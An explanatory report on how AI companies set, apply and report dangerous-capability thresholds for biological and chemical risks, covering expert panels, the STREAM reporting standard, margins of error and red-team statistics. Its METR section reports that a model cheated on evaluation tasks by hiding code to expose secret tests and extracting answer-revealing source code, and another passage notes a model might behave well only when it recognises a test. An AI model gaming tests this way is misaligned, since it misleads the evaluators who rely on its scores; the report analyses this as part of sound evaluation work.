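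Under the rules of November 2025, the Mythos Preview group's result in the virology protocol trial would have just crossed Anthropic's line for its upper threshold. The group averaged 4.3 critical failures, slightly below the line of 4.5. By April the line was 1.8, which the group did not meet, and Anthropic had listed the trial under known weapons.

Crossing the old threshold would not have shown that the model was dangerous, because with 12 participants an average of 4.3 isn't reliably below 4.5, and even the best protocol had two critical failures. But someone who read only the April card would not learn that the model had crossed a threshold the company had set five months earlier.

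Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results", because the model had saturated many of the tests with objective scores. It had also found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model, and it wasn't confident that it had found them all.

### Why fix a line in advance?

A company that has spent months building a model has a strong incentive to conclude that it is safe, and with many kinds of evidence, it can choose which results to emphasize. Suppose a model is over a threshold and each of eight independent tests has a 75% chance of revealing this. The chance that at least one test will be reassuring is 90% (1 − 0.75⁸). If the company decides afterwards which test matters most, it will nearly always have a reassuring one to cite, and its staff may sincerely believe in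 the choice.

Relying on overall judgment is a particular worry in biology because it is harder to show that a model is dangerous than to conclude that it isn't. Showing that a model can help someone build a biological weapon from start to finish would require an experiment that nobody could ethically run. To conclude that it can't, a company only has to identify one missing or uncertain step. That inference is sound when the step is necessary and the test of it is reliable, but overall judgment lets the company decide both points after seeing the results.

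If a developer sets a threshold in advance, outsiders can compare the score with it themselves, and they know what result would have changed the developer's mind. Stein-Perlman thought explaining this "should be easy", unlike better elicitation, which takes more resources. For similar reasons, Gekker and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. Experts are more likely to agree on whether a model can do a specified task than on how much danger it creates. Anthropic, however, has moved away from relying mainly on capability thresholds.

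Defenders of overall judgment can point out that fixed thresholds have often failed. Sonnet 3.7 passed the expert average in virology without consequence, and no model could have reached the uplift threshold of 5. Even a precise, public threshold can have no connection to the harm.

There may also be no natural place to set a pass mark. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts biology with computer security, where a model can act directly on its target. Causing biological harm requires materials, equipment and laboratory work, so SecureBio expects dangerous ability to emerge gradually, along a spectrum of uplift, and thinks a single clear line is unlikely.

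Several kinds of evidence together can also reveal what no single test would. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and then gets a result that is three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The chance rises to about 14%. After three independent results like that, it is about 59%. Results from the same experts or the same version of a model are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower. Rules that consider each test separately could miss this increase if every score were just under its threshold. Experts can also explain why a model failed, which helps in judging whether the next model will fail.

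These are good reasons not to let one score decide whether a model is safe, but weaker reasons not to set thresholds. A company can still conclude that a model is safe after it crosses a threshold, as long as the company has to explain why. Readers can learn from the sequence of thresholds in the virology protocol trial only because Anthropic published them.

SecureBio adds a practical reason to settle some matters beforehand. After Anthropic publicly released its Fable model, officials worried that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide until the department lifted its restrictions. SecureBio fears that a sudden advance in biology, where the danger is harder to measure, would prompt the same improvised response. It wants standard tests, run in the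 same configuration each time, and says governments would still have to decide who can declare a threshold crossed.

### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it again concluded that its model was below the CB-2 threshold. An independent review of the public evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed it but found the assessment too shallow for more capable models.

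The reviewers' main concern was the number of experts. The evaluations that mattered most may have involved fewer than ten, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. If 30% of suitable experts would have found the model alarming, the chance that a panel of three would include none of them is 34% (0.7³). With 12 experts, it is about 1%.

The rating rule in the Mythos Preview card makes small panels a bigger problem. It required at least three experts to give the top rating, but only two chemical weapons experts questioned that model. If the model had been dangerous only in chemistry, their ratings alone could not have triggered the signal. With a third chemical weapons expert, all three would have had to give the top rating.

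The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little computing power on a sequence-design task. People had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on using its tools and an allowance of one million tokens, the units of text that models read and write. The reviewers priced those tokens at $50 and a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. Their prices give a ratio of 6 to 15, not counting the cost of the model's hardware.

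Equal spending is a fair way to compare people and models, but a developer trying to rule out a danger needs to know whether a larger budget would raise the score. A state-backed team would almost certainly spend more than $50. The reviewers asked Anthropic to increase the budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the limit. If the score stayed flat as the budget grew, that would support Anthropic's conclusion better than the present score does.

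Their last criticism was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had let outsiders test a near-final version for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had reported that outside groups, including government bodies, tested for chemical and biological risks. The omission matters more when a conclusion depends on opinion, because readers can't repeat an interview as they can a benchmark. Such an assessment is feasible, since SecureBio had already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material.

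### Warning levels below the threshold

Companies often take precautions before they conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so with Opus 4 in 2025 and again with Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, when it added protections related to novel weapons even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. One proposal is to make such decisions less discretionary by adding warning levels between the existing thresholds. Each level would be based on a measurable sign of progress on a particular bottleneck, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how much an expert has to correct. The company would commit in advance to what it will do at each level.

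The idea is sound because it weighs mistakes the way exam boards do when they set pass marks. Withholding a model needlessly might be as bad as failing to withhold it when necessary, so withholding would require a 50% chance that it is needed. For a cheap precaution, such as hiring ten more experts, failing to act might be nine times as bad as acting needlessly, so a 10% chance would be enough. Partial evidence can often justify an estimate of around 10%, even when it could never establish that a model has crossed CB-2.

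Anthropic's two thresholds for the virology protocol trial could have served this purpose. The company replaced the threshold of 4.5 critical failures with one of 1.8, but it could have kept both, with a modest response at the first and a stronger one at the second. Mythos Preview's 4.3 would then have led to, say, a larger trial and an outside assessment. The result was close enough to 4.5 that it could have fallen below it by chance, but a false alarm would have wasted only some money and a few weeks.

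Warning levels would have many of the same problems as other thresholds. Someone still has to set them, and models will reach the lower ones soon. Completion times and corrections depend on who takes part and how long they have, so a company could avoid reaching a level by changing the trial. People would also learn to ignore warnings that were frequent and had no visible consequence.

Google DeepMind already has something similar. Its alert thresholds trigger a closer look, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI research and misalignment, and the company applies safeguards in proportion. This shows a developer can use intermediate levels. But the company can respond to an alert by moving the threshold, and it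 may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a level, so outsiders can't predict what an alert will lead to.

The proposal would therefore be most useful if it set the response as well as the warning level. A warning level that requires strong safeguards against known weapons would change nothing at a company that already has them. A warning level that required outside testers, a larger expert panel or a bigger computing budget would have addressed each of the reviewers' complaints about Mythos 5.1, without anyone first having to decide whether the model had crossed CB-2.

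## How to report a score that has no passing line

Even a company with warning levels will publish scores that don't trigger any of them. Readers can still learn from such a score if the company explains how it got the number, how uncertain the number is and what to compare it with.

### What STREAM asks for

The most detailed guidance is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, an August 2025 standard for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a company could get full marks for a careful account of a bad benchmark. Readers could then see from the account that the benchmark was bad.

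STREAM allows a benchmark to have no passing score. A company has to state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. If it could, the company gives the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justifies them, and states whether it chose them before running the test. If the test hardly matters to the safety assessment, the company only has to say so.

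The requirements for human baselines are stricter. The company has to report how many people took part, their fields and qualifications, how it recruited them, how long they had, what resources they could use and what motivated them to try hard. It also has to give their scores with a margin of error and describe any differences between their test and the model's. It has to include all of this in its own report, even if the benchmark's designers have already published it. Anthropic reported a score of 14% for biology PhDs on the creative biology questions without giving even the number of people who took part.

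A company that has no human baseline has to explain why. McCaslin and colleagues expect most good reasons to be either that the comparison is infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or that it would be uninformative, for instance because weaker models already score far above experts. The company then has to offer another reference point and describe its main uncertainties. It might survey experts on which scores would worry them or, if its model is behind the frontier, show that a stronger model scores higher. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect when the comparison models keep improving, the problem Anthropic called frog-boiling.

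The last group of criteria covers the conclusion. A company states what it concluded, how much each test contributed, and what results would have changed that conclusion. For full credit, it also states whether it published those conditions or gave them to a credible outsider beforehand. It predicts how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find better ways to use it, and reports how long its staff had to consider the results before release. It also describes serious disagreements. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text for this criterion, three of eight members of an imaginary safety team dissent, and the report gives each one's reason.

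### How well published reports comply

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checks three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM's 28 criteria: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, which leaves 23 to meet. For 16 of these, at least one company met the criterion at least partly, and for eight, at least one met it fully. No company met the other seven, even partly. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have reversed the conclusion.

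These totals use the best result any company achieved on each criterion, so they make the individual reports look better than they were. On their best-documented tests, Google DeepMind at least partly met five of 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic 11 of 23. The three reviewers had all helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying, and it didn't exist when the companies wrote their reports. They did invite the companies to object before settling the marks.

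Two of their examples show how much an omission can matter. When the reviewers added the expert scores missing from Google DeepMind's report, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. (One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test.)

The other example is the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used a version with a single right answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which looks like no progress. On the harder version that SecureBio later recommended, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI couldn't have followed that recommendation before it was published, but a note that the format might hide differences between models would have helped.

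The reviewers thought reports were becoming more detailed, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives its thresholds and panel sizes, supports that impression. But reporting on outside assessments may be getting worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found a decline in quality, and notes that system cards often mention outside evaluators without describing their methods.

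STREAM relies on companies to supply the details. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that collects published results on benchmarks of all kinds. For each result, the software shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are public, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Researchers can see which settings are missing, while policymakers get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

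Ghosh and colleagues applied this to more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% tolerance. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the software didn't read, so the 96.5% figure could overstate companies' secrecy. The disagreements are harder to dismiss, and they are a good reason to doubt a score that only the developer has measured.

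### Five small gains on a 100-question test

Under STREAM, a company gives a margin of error with each score and states the margin's confidence level. If Model A scores 45% on a test of 100 questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so it runs from about 35% to 55%.

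This margin is calculated as if the questions were a random sample of everything the testers might have asked. Running the model ten times on the same questions averages out the randomness in its answers, but it doesn't add any questions. A company that counts ten runs of 100 questions as 1,000 questions will report a margin that is much too small.

Suppose the company's next release, Model B, scores 49%. Both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), about 7 points, and the margin of error is about 14. The 4-point gain is well within that margin, so the company can fairly report no significant change.

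Four more releases follow, each 4 points better than the last, and Model F scores 65%. Each time, the company can report no significant change from the previous model. But Model F is 20 points above Model A, which is more than the margin of about 14 points. A report should compare each new model with a fixed reference model as well as with the previous one. Anthropic stopped doing this during its creative biology series.

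The company should also retest Model A with its current prompts and tools. Otherwise, part of the 20 points could come from better elicitation. If the questions have leaked onto the internet since Model A's training, newer models may also have memorized the answers.

A company can narrow the margin without writing more questions by comparing the models question by question. Most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, so they tell us nothing about which is better. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If the newer model alone is right on b questions and the older one alone on c, then with n questions the gain is (b − c)/n and its margin is about

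1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n.

| Comparison | Gain (points) | Margin from the two averages | Only newer model right | Only older model right | Margin question by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F with Model E | 4 | 13.4 | 7 | 3 | 6.1 |
| Model F with Model A | 20 | 13.5 | 26 | 6 | 10.4 |

The gain over Model E is 4 points, give or take 6, which is still within noise. But a gain of 8 points could now be distinguished from noise, whereas before it would have taken about 14. The margin shrinks less in the comparison with Model A because the two models disagree on more questions. If two models' successes were unrelated, the method wouldn't narrow the margin at all.

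A company already has these counts once it has marked the answers. Publishing them takes one line and gives away nothing about the questions.

### How far a score should move an estimate

Even with a precise score, readers don't know how worried to be. Without a passing line, a company can estimate how likely a dangerous model would be to get that score, and how likely a harmless one would be. Suppose the company counts 60% or more on the invented test as a high score, and believes a dangerous model would score high with probability 0.9 and a harmless model with probability 0.6.

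A high score is then 1.5 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one (0.9 ÷ 0.6), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. If the company had put the chance of danger at 10%, the odds were 1 to 9. A high score raises them to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. A low score multiplies the original odds by a quarter (0.1 ÷ 0.4), which lowers them to 1 to 36, or about 3%.

On these figures, a low score is quite reassuring, while a high score is only slightly worrying. Readers who start from a different estimate can apply the same multipliers. For example, a reader who put the danger at 30% would move to 39% after a high score and to about 10% after a low one.

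The two probabilities are the weak part of this calculation. The 0.6 could come from the record of earlier models. If six of ten models that everyone presumes harmless got a high score, the best estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 26% to 88%. A high score raises the 10% estimate to 28% if the true rate is 26%, but hardly changes it if the true rate is 88%. The ten models may also be closely related, which would make them worth fewer than ten independent cases, and some of them may not be harmless.

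The 0.9 is harder to support because, in biology, nobody has a known dangerous model to run the test on. A company could ask experts to estimate it, as SaferAI's pilot study did for computer security. It could also train a model to have a harmless version of the ability and see how often the test detects it, though the result may not carry over to the real ability.

Elicitation adds to the uncertainty. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a test can establish a minimum for a model's capability, but that testers have no principled way to know whether the model could do better. If 30% of dangerous models would score low on the invented test, rather than 10%, a low score would reduce the estimate only from 10% to about 8%.

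These probabilities are rough guesses, so a company should publish them as ranges and explain where they came from. They are still useful because outsiders can see what to dispute. A biologist who thinks 90% of harmless models would also get a high score would conclude that a high score is no evidence of danger.

### What a clean red-team result can prove

The same reasoning applies when testers try to get harmful answers out of a model and fail. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from July, calculates how much such a clean result is worth. Let p be the share of prompts that get a harmful answer from a model with unacceptable risk, and let r × p be the share for an acceptable one. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds that the model is the riskier kind are multiplied by

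Λ = ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp))ⁿ.

Kaur usually sets r to 0.5, so the acceptable model does harm half as often. The table shows the formula's results for 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

| Harm rate of the riskier model (p) | Odds multiplied by | An estimate of 10% becomes | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.8% | 138 |
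| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 7.9% | 1,386 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 9.8% | 13,862 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 10.0% | 138,629 |

A clean result on a modest benchmark is strong evidence when the harm is common but almost no evidence when it is rare, since even a risky model would probably have produced no harmful answers in 520 attempts. If a company can run at most 100,000 prompts, no clean result can halve the odds that the model is risky for a harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Kaur does not claim that any weapons-related harm is this rare, because those rates are largely unmeasured.

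The limit doesn't depend much on the choice of r. If the acceptable model caused harm a hundredth as often instead of half as often, the company would need about half as many prompts, a small change compared with the thousandfold range in the table.

Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team would get harmful help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign against a model fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1 ÷ 0.9). But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure reduces the odds by only a third. So a high success rate alone doesn't show that a red team's findings are informative.

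Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because an expert who tries a hundred prompts chooses each one based on the last. Similar prompts on a fixed list also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. If they come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the variance rises by a factor of 1.9, and 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. The same correction would widen the margin on Model A's 45% from about 10 points to 13.

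Companies often leave out the counts that readers need to interpret a score. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials. Even exact counts can mislead. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Readers can't tell from this how often a user would get such a response.

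The mathematics is sound and, as Kaur acknowledges, mostly dates from 1983, but the assumptions are less secure. Kaur assumes the harm rates rather than measuring them, and a clean result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies if the model recognised the test and behaved well during it. The paper is also a single-author preprint.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes a score depends on a choice that has no clear right answer. METR (2026) had to make such a choice in June when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it can complete half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

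Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its draft submissions to expose the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR published the result calculated three ways, each treating the cheating differently.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
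| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. If it had published only the standard figure, readers would have concluded that Sol was weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had estimated at 16 hours or more.

Each rule is defensible. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure could understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out cheating attempts is less neutral than it sounds, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

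METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are weaker evidence than a direct measurement, because outsiders can't check all of OpenAI's scores and a new model could depart from the trend. But METR stated this reasoning, so readers can give the conclusion less weight.

METR also disclosed limits on its independence. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR wrote that it hadn't changed its conclusions or tone as a result, but that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

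Evaluators face the same choice when a model refuses questions on a biology benchmark. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's scores under both ways of counting refusals, which is the right approach whenever the scoring rule could change the conclusion.

### What the law requires, and what companies may leave out

The law requires companies to disclose some of this, though often not to the public. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a document developers can voluntarily use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report has to justify why the risks are acceptable, include test results with samples of the model's answers, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. That last item is close to STREAM's requirement to state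 what would have changed the conclusion. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

California's SB-53 gives the public more information. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe margins of error, human baselines or scoring rules, so a company could probably comply with a report that would do badly under STREAM.

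NIST, the US standards agency, issued voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. An attacker with a list of the dangerous questions a model answers correctly would know when to trust it, and a full account of elicitation could help people get around safeguards. Published questions can also end up in training data and spoil the test. SB-53 allows companies to redact information to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. They have to describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

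A company can often remove only the hazardous part. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), guidance from an industry body, recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark with details such as the name of the virus blacked out. For anything more sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company show the material to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in its report. A company that does this loses no marks under STREAM.

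The reliability of such a statement depends on the outsider's access and independence. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's so that the company can't take its findings out of context. It also issues corrections. It gives developers only summary scores, which prevents them from training for particular tasks. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, METR, SecureBio, Epoch AI and a dozen universities were among the institutions behind AEF-1, a mid-2026 checklist for showing that an outside evaluation had enough independence, access and transparency to be meaningful.

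Secrecy is a poor reason to leave out the statistics, because the number of experts who took a test, the margin of error, and the number of questions on which two models differ would not help someone planning an attack.

### The same numbers, reported twice

Suppose the company with the invented test is about to release Model F. It could write:

> Model F scored 65% on our 100-question test of laboratory troubleshooting. Its predecessor, Model E, scored 61%, and the difference is not statistically significant. Nobody has established that any score on this test indicates danger, and we estimate an 86% probability that the model is harmless.

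Every statement in this paragraph is accurate. But the company leaves out Model A, so readers can't see that its models have gained 20 points. It also omits that its estimate before the test was 90%, which makes a slightly worrying result seem reassuring. A critic could mislead people with the same scores by announcing that Model F is "44% more capable" than Model A (65 ÷ 45) without mentioning the margin of error or what the test measures.

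An honest report takes more space:

> Model F answered 65 of 100 questions on laboratory troubleshooting correctly (95% interval 56% to 74%). It had one attempt at each question and could search the web, and we used a version trained not to refuse. It scored 4 points higher than Model E, our previous release (interval −2 to 10), and 20 points higher than Model A, our fixed reference (10 to 30). We retested both with the same prompts and tools and compared them with Model F question by question. This test has no passing score, and we have no human baseline yet because recruiting 20 specialists will take four months. Before the test, we told a government AI institute that we would count 60% or more as a high score, and that we would run a trial with human participants if the gain over Model A was clearly above zero. The gain was clearly above zero, and the trial has begun. Our specialists guess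 that 90% of dangerous models would get a high score. Six of ten earlier models that we presume harmless did so. Given those figures, the result raises our estimate that Model F is dangerous from 10% to 14%, but ten models are so few that the new estimate could be anywhere from 10% to 28%. The test doesn't settle whether Model F could help someone cause serious harm, so until we have the trial results, we will use the safeguards we would require if it could.
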